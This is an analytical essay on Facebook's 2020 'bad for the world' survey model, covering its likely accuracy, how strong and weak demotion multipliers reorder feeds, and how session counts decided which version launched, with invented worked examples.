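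In an invented example, viewers would call 10,000 out of 100,000 post views bad for the world, and the model flags 5,000 views, of which 2,000 are bad. Its precision, the share of flagged views that are bad, is 40 per cent. Its recall, the share of bad views that it flags, is 20 per cent. A flagged view is four times as likely to be bad as an average one. But Facebook would also demote 3,000 views that viewers would not have objected to, and would miss 8,000 bad ones. The correlation between flags and answers in this example is 0.23, so a model like the one at the workshop could plausibly perform about this well.

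Accuracy would be a misleading measure of this model. It classifies 89,000 of the 100,000 views correctly (2,000 that it flags and 87,000 that it doesn't), but a model that never flagged anything would classify 90,000 correctly.

The team could change the mix of errors by moving the threshold, the probability above which it treats a post as bad. These figures are also invented:

| Threshold | Views flagged | Bad views among them | Precision | Recall | Views wrongly flagged |
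|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 6% | 400 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 20% | 3,000 |
| Low | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 50% | 15,000 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches 3,000 more bad views but wrongly flags 12,000 more acceptable ones, or four mistakes for every correct flag. The model's most confident predictions are its most accurate, so each time the threshold is lowered, a larger share of the newly flagged views are mistakes. How much a mistake matters depends on how far the post then drops in the feed, which the team changed between its two experiments.

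Bakhshi and colleagues published the thresholds they used. They demoted a video when the predicted probability of a favourable answer was below 0.38, a level chosen so that about 60 per cent of the predictions below it would be right. They promoted a video when the probability was above 0.76, where 80 per cent of predictions were right, and made no change to videos in between.

The Reels model, which predicts whether a video matches the viewer's interests, had a precision of 63.2 per cent and a recall of 66.1 per cent, compared with 48.3 and 45.4 per cent for the rules Meta had previously used to guess people's interests. The 2020 model probably performed worse than the Reels model, because what people watch and like is a much better guide to their interests than to what they think is bad for the world.

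### Where the predictions go wrong

A model can perform very poorly on some posts without its average showing it. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same survey model worked better on some subjects than others (the example was cats and politics) and better for some users than others. They thought extra answers might be needed where the model was weak. If 1,000 of the 5,000 flagged views in the invented example above were in a language with few survey answers, and only 100 of those were bad, precision would be 10 per cent for that language but still 40 per cent overall.

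The first version of TikTok's model for the suitability question had an AUC of 0.78 overall, but only 0.67 for the quarter of users least likely to answer surveys. Weighting the answers raised the lower figure to 0.70. Language, region and device were also the three most important features in TikTok's models, so their predictions depended heavily on who and where the viewer was.

A model can also learn to rely on a trait that is only correlated with what it is meant to predict. In a 2022 experiment cited by Cunningham and colleagues, users' desire to see more tweets like the one in front of them was 0.18 standard deviations lower when the tweet was political. If political posts on Facebook also got worse answers on average, a model could reduce its log loss by raising the predicted probability of a bad answer for anything political. The News Feed would then demote a county's notice about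 polling hours along with a false story about the vote. The team could have checked whether the model flagged political posts more often than others among posts that users had *not* called bad. There is no public record of such a check.

The third problem is drift, where the world changes after the model is trained. A model trained on answers from the summer of 2020 would have had few examples of the false stories about discarded ballots and miscounted votes that spread after the November election. Its calibration could also fail. If users called 5 per cent of posts bad in a quiet month and 15 per cent in a tense one, a model fitted to the quiet month would predict a third of the true rate. Early reactions to a post might have helped the model adapt, because angry comment threads can look much the same whatever the subject.

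Retraining on new answers is the obvious remedy, but the answers arrive slowly. Meta collects thousands of them a day for its video surveys. If it collected 5,000, a new story that made up 1 per cent of views would bring in 50 answers a day across all languages. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed model of people's preferences quickly goes out of date, and their system at Kuaishou learns from each new batch of answers. In a seven-day test, it reduced "dissatisfied" answers by 0.7 per cent in one part of the service and 1.1 per cent in another. The new system also differed from the old in several other ways, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresher answers.

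### Learning from the "X" button

Facebook gave a public account of its survey-based predictions in April 2021, five months after the Times article. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta wrote that besides asking whether posts were worth people's time, the company would now also ask which posts they found inspiring and whether they wanted more or less of topics such as cooking, sports and politics. Gupta was more guarded about unwelcome posts, calling them "a sensitive area", and said Facebook would look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. The account does not mention the "bad for the world" question, although the company had by then approved a ranking change based on it.

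Gupta also announced a test of a more prominent "X" in the corner of each post, which hides the post and tells Facebook to show fewer like it. The company launched the button fully that September. Clicks on it provide another source of labels, and Facebook fed such clicks into a model called p(dislike), which it used in ranking. According to a 2022 internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, this change raised several survey measures compared with a control group:

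| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Post is "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Post helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Post leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

These are good results for a signal that measures only personal annoyance. They suggest that the posts people want out of their own feeds overlap a good deal with the posts that make political discussion worse. They don't show whether p(dislike) worked better than the "bad for the world" model, because the Times gave no figures for how much objectionable content that model removed.

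The button sits on every post, so the company can collect labels without interrupting anyone, but people rarely use it. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about once for every 200 positive ones. People can also use such buttons to hurt an opponent, so some platforms limit how much any one person's clicks count.

A click is also harder to interpret than a survey answer. In Meta's example, someone who clicks "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts about cars or fewer posts from the cousin. Because these clicks are rare, Meta first trained its Show More/Show Less model to predict likes and shares, which are far more common, and then adjusted it using the clicks. Facebook could have trained a "bad for the world" model the same way, but the model might have kept some of the engagement patterns that the survey was meant to correct.

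### Language models as raters

Large language models are a newer way to address the shortage of labels, since they can rate a post without involving any users. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) describes how the App Store's search team added language models' judgments to its training data. These judgments helped most with rare searches, where the team had little reliable data on users' behaviour. For a feed, the equivalent would be posts in languages with few speakers, or about events too recent for many people to have answered a survey.

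Such ratings can take far too long to produce for a live feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to rate posts for personalised feeds, and each round took several minutes. They suggest training smaller models on users' preferences. A platform could also have the large model label posts in advance and train a small, fast classifier on the labels.

"Bad for the world" is awkward for a language model to rate because it has no precise definition. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had a language model label posts for 19 values, such as caring and achievement, and then reordered people's feeds on X by the values each person had chosen. Participants could tell the reordered feeds from the originals, though less easily when they had combined several values. This method relies on psychologists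 having defined each value precisely. The right answer for "bad for the world" is whatever users would say, so a model would have to predict the opinions of people who disagree with one another.

Language models also learn stand-ins. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared several models' ratings of news comments with those of human raters. Among comments that most raters had called non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 per cent of those with no "you" or similar form of address as toxic, and 51 per cent of those with four or more such words. The figures for a single human rater were 6 and 10 per cent. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

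Overall agreement with human raters did not reveal the problem. In one comparison, a version of Haiku agreed with the raters better than Google's Gemma did, but its ratings made toxicity appear to rise as threads got deeper, while Gemma's ratings and the human ones showed a slight fall. Yue and Vance therefore use the model's ratings to decide which comments people should label, and correct the result with those labels. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. Their method corrects statistics about a whole collection of comments, not individual scores, so a platform that demoted individual posts would still need users' answers to train and check its classifier.

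## Strong and weak demotion: the two experiments

The model gave each post a probability of being "bad for the world". The two experiments differed in which posts Facebook's team demoted based on that probability and how far it moved them down.

The first version made objectionable content less visible but cost Facebook visits. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in the internal summary that Roose and colleagues reviewed, and it gave the decrease as its reason for trying a different approach. The second version avoided that loss. The Times reported these differences:

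| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts demoted | Posts predicted to be "bad for the world" | A larger set of such posts |
| Cut to each post | Stronger | Weaker |
| Objectionable content | Less visible | More left in feeds than under the first version |
| Sessions | Fell | Did not fall |
| Time spent | Not reported | Did not fall |

Posts that the first version had demoted heavily therefore dropped less under the second, and some posts that the first had not demoted now dropped a little. The Times did not report how much objectionable content the second version removed compared with no demotion, or whether it demoted every post in the larger set equally or the worst ones more.

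### Demotion as a multiplier

Facebook usually demoted a post by taking a percentage off its ranking score. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Washington Post's analysis of leaked documents, puts the cut at between 50 and 90 per cent for posts the company considered harmful, such as hateful messages and disinformation. If the "bad for the world" demotion worked the same way, which is likely but unconfirmed, its formula would have been

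$$V' = m(p) \times V$$

where *V* is the ranking score, *p* is the model's prediction for the post, and *m(p)* is a multiplier between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 1 leaves the post alone, and a multiplier of 0.1 takes away 90 per cent of its score.

The choice between the two versions comes down to the shape of *m(p)*. As an illustration, a steep rule might multiply the score by 0.1 when *p* is at least 0.7 and leave all other posts alone. A shallow rule might multiply by 0.8 whenever *p* is at least 0.5. Three posts that each start with a score of 100 would end up as follows:

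| Predicted probability | Score under the steep rule | Score under the shallow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 |

The steep rule is harder to defend when the model is imprecise. A post with a probability of 0.69 keeps its whole score and a post with 0.71 loses nine-tenths of it, although such a small difference in the model's estimates means little. Under the shallow rule, a post just above the cut-off loses only a fifth of its score. A team can avoid the jump by making the reduction grow with the probability. For example, *m(p)* = 1 − *p*/2 would take 40 per cent off the score of a post at 0.8 and 10 per cent off that of a post at 0.2.

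Facebook now uses something like this graded approach. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, the size of a reduction may depend on the confidence level of its systems' predictions and on how often the person posting has broken the rules. That page is too recent to show what the team did in 2020.

### Why the same cut can move one post and not another

A demotion has an effect only if it changes the order of the feed. If a post has a score of *S* and the next post has a score of *T*, multiplying the first score by *m* moves that post below the next one only when *m* × *S* is less than *T*. A weak demotion may therefore leave a post in place if its score is far above the next one's.

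The table below shows how demotion affects one post in two invented feeds of six posts each. The post starts at the top of both feeds with a score of 100. In the crowded feed, the other posts score 95, 90, 85, 78 and 40. In the spread-out feed, they score 70, 60, 45, 30 and 20.

| Multiplier | New score | Place in the crowded feed | Place in the spread-out feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no demotion) | 100 | 1st | 1st |
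| 0.8 | 80 | 4th | 1st |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5th | 3rd |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6th | 6th |

A viewer who reads only the top three posts would miss the demoted post in the crowded feed after a 20 per cent cut, but would still see it in the spread-out feed after a 50 per cent cut. Another weakness of a wide rule is that two posts with the same multiplier keep their relative order. If every post in someone's feed were flagged, the shallow rule would not change the feed at all.

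In 2019 Facebook's data scientists discovered that some posts scored so high that halving their scores made no difference to where they appeared, Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post in October 2021. Facebook had set no upper limit on a post's score. The average post scored a few hundred points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, but a score could reach a billion or more. Facebook would have had to halve a billion-point score 22 times to rank that post below posts that scored 300.

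Some bonuses in the score were also far larger than any demotion. Facebook weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as recorded video, photos or text until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, after which it cut the maximum to 60 times. With the full 600-fold bonus, a live video would still have had 60 times the usual weight after a 90 per cent demotion.

This probably mattered for the "bad for the world" model. Users gave the worst ratings to posts with very high reach, and a post usually needs high scores in many people's feeds to spread that widely. The multiplier would then have been least effective on the posts users objected to most often, and a mild multiplier even less effective, which may partly explain why the second version left more objectionable posts in place.

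One way around the problem is to move posts by position instead of by score. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers who rearrange people's feeds with a browser extension, suggests moving a harmful post down by a fixed number of places, such as 100, or by a number that increases with how harmful the post is. A post with a score of a billion would then fall as far as any other.

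Another way is to stop the score from getting so high. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the Wall Street Journal, report that in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at their workshop also had special ranking rules for political and health posts. This approach removes the reward for provoking an argument, but it applies to good political posts as well as bad ones.

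### From a lower place to fewer views

A software fault gives a rough idea of how much Facebook's demotions reduced views. From October 2021, its systems repeatedly failed to demote posts as intended, and views of the affected content rose by up to 30 per cent, according to a Verge report summarised by Search Engine Land. Meta said it fixed the bug on 11 March 2022 and that the bug had no meaningful long-term impact on its metrics.

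If the fault had switched the demotions off completely, a 30 per cent rise in views would mean that they normally removed up to 23 per cent of views (1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23), far less than the 50 to 90 per cent by which they cut scores. The comparison is rough because the fault may have affected only some of the demotions, in which case their full effect was larger.

Resharing can instead magnify the effect of a small demotion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that each user would see it. Without demotion, the post reached most of the network. Reducing that chance by 10 per cent changed little, but reducing it by 20 per cent cut the post's reach tenfold.

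The drop is sudden because a post keeps spreading only if each group of viewers passes it on to a larger group. Suppose every 100 viewers of a post bring in another 120. After a 10 per cent cut they bring in 108, so the post still spreads. After a 20 per cent cut they bring in 96, and it gradually stops spreading. Narayanan does not treat the exact figures as important, and the threshold would differ for each post. But on posts that were only just spreading, a mild demotion could have worked much better than its size suggests.

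An ordinary A/B test would miss much of this effect. If only 1 per cent of users have the new ranking, nearly everyone who might reshare a post still has the old one, so the post spreads almost as fast as before. After a full launch, the demotion applies at every reshare. The second version may therefore have removed more objectionable content after launch than it did in the test.

### A trade-off in numbers

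Demoting more posts weakly could keep most of the benefit of demoting fewer posts strongly, while losing far fewer sessions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model rates 20 of every 1,000 post views as high-risk, and viewers would call 80 per cent of these bad for the world. It rates another 80 as medium-risk, and viewers would call 60 per cent of these bad.

The steep rule removes 90 per cent of the high-risk views, while the shallow rule removes 20 per cent of both medium-risk and high-risk views. To compare how much each rule reduces return visits to Facebook, suppose also that a medium-risk view contributes one unit towards bringing people back and a high-risk view contributes five.

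| | Steep rule | Shallow rule |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk views removed | 18 | 4 |
| Medium-risk views removed | 0 | 16 |
| Total views removed | 18 | 20 |
| Bad views removed | 14.4 | 3.2 + 9.6 = 12.8 |
| Acceptable views removed | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Session cost in units | 18 × 5 = 90 | (4 × 5) + (16 × 1) = 36 |

The shallow rule gives up 11 per cent of the benefit and avoids 60 per cent of the downside. It removes twice as many views that nobody would have objected to, but spreads that loss over many posts. The overall pattern matches the one the Times reported.

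The saving depends on the assumption that a high-risk view does five times as much as a medium-risk view to bring people back. With other ratios, the costs are:

| Session value of a high-risk view, relative to a medium-risk view | Cost of the steep rule | Cost of the shallow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 5 | 90 | 36 |
| 10 | 180 | 56 |

If high-risk and medium-risk views count equally, the shallow rule loses more sessions and removes fewer bad views than the other rule. It removes more bad views per session lost only when a high-risk view counts more than about 1.3 times as much as a medium-risk one.

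The small loss of benefit depends on a different assumption, that the model is nearly as good at picking out medium-risk posts as high-risk ones. If viewers would call only 60 per cent of the high-risk views and 25 per cent of the medium-risk views bad, the steep rule removes 10.8 bad views and the shallow rule removes 6.4, so the shallow rule loses 41 per cent of the benefit. Survey models are usually weak, so this case may be closer to Facebook's situation.

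The example also treats all bad views as equally harmful, so a view of a post that encourages violence counts the same as a view of one that exaggerates a celebrity's illness. If a bad view in the high-risk group did three times as much harm as one in the medium-risk group, the steep rule would prevent 43.2 units of harm and the shallow rule 19.2.

Removing one bad view reduces sessions by 6.25 units in the high-risk group but by only about 1.7 in the medium-risk group. A team that wanted to remove as many bad views as possible for a given loss of sessions would, oddly, start with the medium-risk posts and leave the worst ones alone, because the worst ones bring people back. Facebook's team does not appear to have gone that far, but judging a test by bad views and sessions encourages that choice.

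### Would milder cuts cost less anyway?

The second version could have protected sessions even if the worst posts were no better than others at bringing people back. People may not notice small changes. Someone who loses one in five of the posts they enjoy arguing about still has plenty left, while someone who loses nine in ten may find the feed dull and open it less. If the loss of sessions grew with the square of the cut, and all views counted equally, the loss in the example would be 20 × 0.9², or 16.2 units, under the steep rule and 100 × 0.2², or 4 units, under the shallow rule, which is about 75 per cent less.

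A test at LinkedIn offers some support for the idea that gentler multipliers reduce use of a feed less. *MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024) describes a rule that lowers the scores of posts when several come from the same creator. The creator's top post keeps its score, the second post's score is multiplied by a factor below 1, and the third's by that factor squared. LinkedIn tried factors from 0.6 to 0.9, so a creator's third post kept between 36 and 81 per cent of its score. Milder cuts (higher factors) generally led to more engagement, though the mildest was not necessarily the best. This is indirect evidence about Facebook, because LinkedIn demoted repetitive posts rather than harmful ones and measured engagement rather than sessions.

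Demoting objectionable posts does not always make people use a platform less. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, and to check every minute whether one of the three was the active page. Taken together, the algorithms it tested reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. However, one of them, Diverse Approval, had no statistically significant effect on active time on Facebook or Reddit and reduced it on X.

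The researchers explain the Facebook result by suggesting that the company had probably already tuned its feed to maximise active time, so almost any change would reduce it. If so, the drop in sessions in 2020 may have had little to do with the demoted posts being bad for the world, and demoting a random set of equally prominent posts might have reduced sessions too. Testing a random demotion would have been a useful comparison, but there is no report that Facebook did so.

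### Which data would settle it

Facebook's two experiments changed the number of demoted posts and the size of the cut together, so the results can't show which change protected sessions. The team could have separated them by running several groups at once:

| Group | High-risk posts | Medium-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No cut | No cut |
| A | 20% fewer views | No cut |
| B | 90% fewer views | No cut |
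| C | No cut | 20% fewer views |

If group A lost far more sessions per removed view than group C, high-risk posts did more to bring people back. It may also be true that people overlook small changes. That idea would gain support if group B lost much more than 4.5 times as many sessions as group A, because the loss would have grown faster than the size of the cut.

The team would also have needed new survey answers from each risk band to find out how many of the removed views were of posts people would have called bad for the world. It would have needed a record of which posts replaced them, because the effect on sessions depends partly on whether the replacement is a friend's news or a dull advertisement for a page.

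The most useful missing figure is the margin of error on the second result. "Did not reduce sessions" could mean there was no loss, or a loss too small for the test to detect. Suppose the first version cut sessions by 0.10 per cent and the test could measure changes to within 0.05 percentage points. In the worked example, the shallow rule caused 40 per cent of the steep rule's loss, which here would be a fall of 0.04 per cent. Analysts would have reported no significant change despite a real loss.

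### How staff chose demotion rules

The leaked documents show that Facebook's staff treated demotion as a trade-off with several drawbacks, not only lost sessions. Cameron and colleagues describe a document called "Integrity Tradeoffs", which weighs posts that people find worth their time against posts that Facebook demotes. Another document proposes ways to measure and limit the "collateral damage" that demotions do to viewers' feeds. An explainer from 2020, "Has Disaster Been Averted?", covers measures, fairly new at the time, of how well demotions worked overall.

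"Demotion Strategies for High-Quality Integrity Signals" aims instead to discourage people from posting bad material, which favours steep demotion. A spammer who loses 20 per cent of an audience can make up for it by posting more often, while one who loses 90 per cent may give up. The "bad for the world" tests, as the Times reported them, measured how viewers reacted, and a short test on some users would be poor evidence of whether posters changed their habits.

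Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, which draws on a conversation with a former integrity worker, cautions that anyone at Facebook could post on the internal network, so a proposal in these documents was not a company decision. This matters less for the "bad for the world" summary, which reported tests the team had already run.

In an undated document, "Demoting on Integrity Signals is not enough", an employee explained why targeted demotion was difficult. Staff could use even imprecise models to measure whether a ranking change was increasing hate speech or misinformation overall, because errors on individual posts matter less in a total. But they could not use the same models to demote harmful posts without also demoting many harmless ones. Weak demotion is one response to this problem, since it limits the harm from each mistake.

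Another response is to slow harmful posts without using a model to judge whether each post is harmful. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* was a plan to compare three ways of doing this in countries at risk of violence. The first slowed posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares. The second demoted posts that were at least two reshares away from the original. The third removed from the ranking score a prediction of how much sharing a post would cause further down the chain.

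Staff said they preferred these measures because they caught more of the dangerous material in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where fact-checkers and classifiers missed a great deal. Staff also thought the measures were easier to defend, because they changed how posts spread without requiring judgments about particular ones. The disadvantage is that they can also slow useful posts that spread through reshares, such as missing-person notices. The team planned to track the effect on "essential content", probably for this reason, judging by the name.

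Facebook planned to assign 3 per cent of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States, to the three measures and another 1 per cent to a control group, for one month. This let Facebook test several kinds of demotion side by side, which it needed to do to answer the question about the "bad for the world" model. Staff planned to check sessions, among other outcomes, but did not state in the announcement how large a fall in sessions they would accept for a given fall in harm.

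## How the number of sessions decided which version was launched

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes how Facebook tested changes to the News Feed before launching them. Krishna Gade, the News Feed's engineering manager from 2016 to 2018, helped with the account. A team trained a new model, either to reorder posts or to catch ones that broke the rules, and tested it on a small subset of users to measure how it affected their use of Facebook. If the model reduced engagement too much, Facebook discarded it. Otherwise, Facebook deployed the model and kept monitoring it. Hao wrote in March 2021 that the process was still the same.

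The team tested two versions of the "bad for the world" model. The first reduced the number of sessions. The company approved the second, which did not reduce them.

### Four levels of goals

People who say that a platform "maximises" something may mean a goal for the whole company or a number in a formula. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels:

| Level | What the platform uses it for | Typical measures |
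|---|---|---|
| Company goals | Judging the company or a team | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goals | Comparing users who got a team's changes with a holdout, usually over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users, post views or quality |
| Launch measures | Deciding on one change after an A/B test of 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, post views or quality |
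| Ranking weights | Scoring each post for each viewer | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The survey prediction lowered the scores of particular posts. Sessions could not enter the formula in the same way, because a return visit isn't tied to any one post. They mattered in deciding which version to launch, and probably in team and company goals. Hao reports that Facebook's teams had long tried to raise a similar measure called L6/7, the share of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media companies, told a Senate hearing in April 2021 that Facebook judged teams by sessions and by growth in the number of people active over seven days.

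Platforms use holdouts as well as launch tests because small losses add up. Suppose a team launches 30 changes in a year, each of which reduces sessions by 0.02 per cent, and its tests can detect only losses of 0.05 per cent or more. Every change would pass, but together they would reduce sessions by about 0.6 per cent, which a comparison with the holdout would reveal.

Facebook also had a company-level measure of harmful content called prevalence, the percentage of views that go to posts that break its rules. Facebook (2021) called it the main metric for judging enforcement. Hate speech fell from 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 to 7 or 8 in the last quarter of 2020. Facebook credited that quarter's improvements in prevalence mainly to changes in the News Feed, so staff could get demotions launched.

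But prevalence covers only rule-breaking posts. If a team reduced views of a misleading but permitted video that users called bad for the world, prevalence would not change, while executives would see any loss of sessions in the figures they watched. The "bad for the world" team may have had a separate goal based on its survey, but nobody has reported one.

### Who had to agree

A good test result was not always enough to launch a change. According to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), every significant new ranking change from the integrity teams needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Staff nicknamed the process "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set it up, said it addressed a reasonable worry that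 overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. If the departments could not agree, they took the dispute to Zuckerberg.

An earlier dispute over the News Feed also ended with a weaker version of the original idea, as the "bad for the world" experiments did. In 2017 the News Feed integrity team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts favoured mostly by hyperactive users. Under Facebook's metrics, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than someone who did so on 15. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried about the effect on publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. After hearing both sides in a short meeting, Zuckerberg told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80 per cent. The reported objection, however, was about fairness to publishers rather than lost visits.

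The integrity teams had also lost some of their mandate by 2020. When Facebook reorganised the News Feed team in September 2018, managers told staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Facebook (2020) still described ranking in similar terms in December 2020, when it told senators that the algorithm predicted which posts were most relevant to the individual user. That aim does not fit well with a model that predicts which posts are bad for the world.

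There is no report that an executive rejected the first version of the model. The team wrote in its summary that it tried something else because sessions fell, and staff may have dropped the first version because they expected executives to refuse it. Roose and colleagues noted that executives monitored sessions closely, and staff who know this can drop a version that lowers sessions without being told to.

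### What a tenth of one per cent means

The size of the fall in sessions is not public, but executives might have cared about even a tiny one. If, hypothetically, two billion people each opened Facebook ten times a day, there would be 20 billion sessions a day, and a fall of 0.1 per cent would mean 20 million fewer.

The same fall means one fewer visit per user every 100 days, which hardly anyone would notice, but it could be expensive for the company. Hagey and Horwitz put its 2020 revenue at $86 billion, nearly all from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. If revenue fell in proportion to sessions, a 0.1 per cent drop would be $86 million a year. That overstates the loss from a change to Facebook alone, because the total includes Instagram, and the visits people skip may be short ones with few advertisements.

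### A limit on lost sessions, or a price for them

The reported decision looks like a constrained choice, in which the team reduces views of bad posts as far as it can without losing sessions. If *a* is a version of the demotion, *B(a)* is the number of views per day that go to posts the viewer would call bad for the world, and *S(a)* is the number of sessions per day, the team solves

$$\min_a B(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(a) \ge S(0)$$

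where *S(0)* is the number of sessions with no demotion.

The company could instead put a price on each lost session and choose the version with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_a \; B(a) + \lambda\,[S(0) - S(a)]$$

λ (lambda) is the number of bad views the company would accept to keep one session. A λ of 3 means losing one session is as bad as three more bad views.

These invented figures show how the two rules can differ:

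| Version | Bad views removed per day | Sessions lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No demotion | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | 100 million | 20 million |
| Weak | 60 million | 0 |

Under the limit on lost sessions, a company would launch the weak version because the strong one loses sessions. If it instead counts each lost session as equal to λ bad views, the choice depends on λ. The strong version removes 40 million more bad views than the weak one but loses 20 million sessions, or one session for every two extra bad views removed. The company would therefore launch the strong version if λ is below 2 and the weak version if λ is above 2.

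Facebook's choice therefore doesn't prove that it had a strict limit on lost sessions. It might have weighed the two losses and decided that removing the extra bad views wasn't worth losing the sessions. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what Facebook did with a change that removed a great deal of bad content but lost very few sessions. Suppose a third version removed 500 million bad views and lost 1 million sessions. Compared with the weak version, it would remove 440 more bad views for every session lost. A strict limit would rule it out, but a company weighing the two losses would launch it unless λ, the number of bad views it counted as equal to one session, was above 440.

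A strict limit can block a very good trade, but it has practical advantages. Staff don't have to agree on how many bad posts a visit is worth, which is hard to settle in a launch meeting. A limit also stops losses that look acceptable individually from adding up. If 50 teams each launched a change that reduced sessions by 0.1 per cent, Facebook would lose almost 5 per cent of its sessions.

Gade said that Facebook discarded models that reduced engagement "too much", which suggests that it may have allowed a small drop in sessions. At 20 billion sessions a day, a tolerance of 0.05 per cent would allow a change to lose up to 10 million. The third version would pass and the strong version would fail.

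It also matters whether the limit applies to each launch or to a team's work over half a year. A team could combine the third version with an unrelated improvement that gained 5 million sessions, such as showing more posts from close friends. The third version would break a strict limit on its own, but the two changes together, measured against a holdout, would gain 4 million sessions and remove 500 million bad views. There is no public account of whether Facebook let integrity teams offset losses in this way.

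Meta has also described a limit on harm. In written answers to senators in 2023, it said it would not consider an organisation successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. If Facebook had applied both limits strictly, staff could not have launched a change that reduced sessions or increased harm, however much it improved the other measure. This would have favoured the existing feed. The evidence for the limit on sessions comes from a reported decision, and the evidence for the limit on harm comes from Meta's description of its own standards.

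### The dispute over growth

Several employees told Roose and colleagues that they often had to show that fixes for problems such as misinformation would not anger powerful partisans or slow Facebook's growth. The "bad for the world" tests illustrated the concern about growth. To illustrate the concern about partisans, the article described "correct the record", a feature that would have notified users after they had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. Two people familiar with the discussions said that policy executives vetoed it because they feared the notices would go disproportionately to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites.

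Guy Rosen, the integrity executive, said the feature had been less effective than hoped. He also denied that Facebook had shelved either this feature or the hate-bait classifier because of politics or lost usage. As the Times reported it, his denial did not cover the "bad for the world" model.

Joe Osborne, the spokesman, said that Facebook had a framework called "Better Decisions" for handling tensions between goals. He added that no News Feed change is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". This is compatible with the employees' account. The reported loss in the first test was in sessions, and people can open an app less often without spending less time on it. Facebook could also have wanted the demotion because of the survey and chosen the weaker version because of sessions, in which case neither was the only reason for the change.

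Osborne also objected that the sources had no decision-making authority. This objection has some merit here, because such staff might not know why executives approved the second version or whether those executives would have accepted a small loss.

Hao went further than the employees in the Times article and wrote that Facebook's leaders had repeatedly weakened or halted work on misinformation because it would undermine growth. The "bad for the world" model fits "weakened" better than "halted". Horwitz and Seetharaman's account of Sparing Sharing shows that executives could weaken a project for reasons other than growth.

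After the April 2021 hearing, Senator Chris Coons asked the company to list the metrics it used to set goals for its product teams, particularly the News Feed team, and to say whether Harris was right about sessions. Meta's written reply, dated February 2023, did not include a list. Meta called its evaluation process "holistic" and said that staff had goals for safety, security, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content. For the question about Harris, it referred Coons to that same answer. Coons also asked who resolved conflicts between the company's top-level goals and its integrity goals. Meta did not name anyone and said only that its process was set up to build the best app over the long term.

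The week of the Times article, Roddy Lindsay, the founder of a health-services startup, argued in The Information that training algorithms on user surveys had enormous promise if Facebook was willing to risk a short-term loss. In the terms above, Lindsay wanted a looser limit or a lower λ. How much Facebook would have lost depends on whether the drop in sessions was in fact short-term.

### Facebook's case that harmful content is bad for business

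Facebook's executives denied that there was a basic conflict between reducing harm and making money. At a House hearing in July 2020, Zuckerberg said the company had no incentive to carry harmful content, because people don't like it (quoted in The Markup's *Facebook Had an Anxiety-Producing 2020*, 2020). Raychoudhury's *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021), published on Facebook's research site, argued that people use Facebook's apps only if the apps have a positive effect on their lives, and that polarising and extremist posts drive away both users and advertisers. Raychoudhury's example was Stop Hate for Profit, a 2020 campaign in which advertisers boycotted Facebook.

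The first experiment seems to contradict this, since people saw less objectionable content and came back less often. But Raychoudhury was writing about extremism, which is probably a small part of what users call bad for the world. People might be glad to see less hate speech and still miss the celebrity gossip and political quarrels that the model also pushed down.

Raychoudhury's argument about advertisers is harder to test. A company that leaves because its ad appeared beside a hateful post does not reduce the number of sessions, and a test lasting a week or two would probably not catch it leaving. If the argument was right, a launch rule based on sessions left out one of the main financial benefits of the demotion, and Facebook had a business reason to accept some lost visits.

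### Engagement or return visits

Facebook launched a demotion based on users' judgments of what was bad for the world. The measure that counted against the first version was sessions, which Cunningham and colleagues classify as retention rather than engagement, because opening the app is an active choice to use the platform. Critics would therefore be wrong to describe the episode as Facebook's values losing to engagement.

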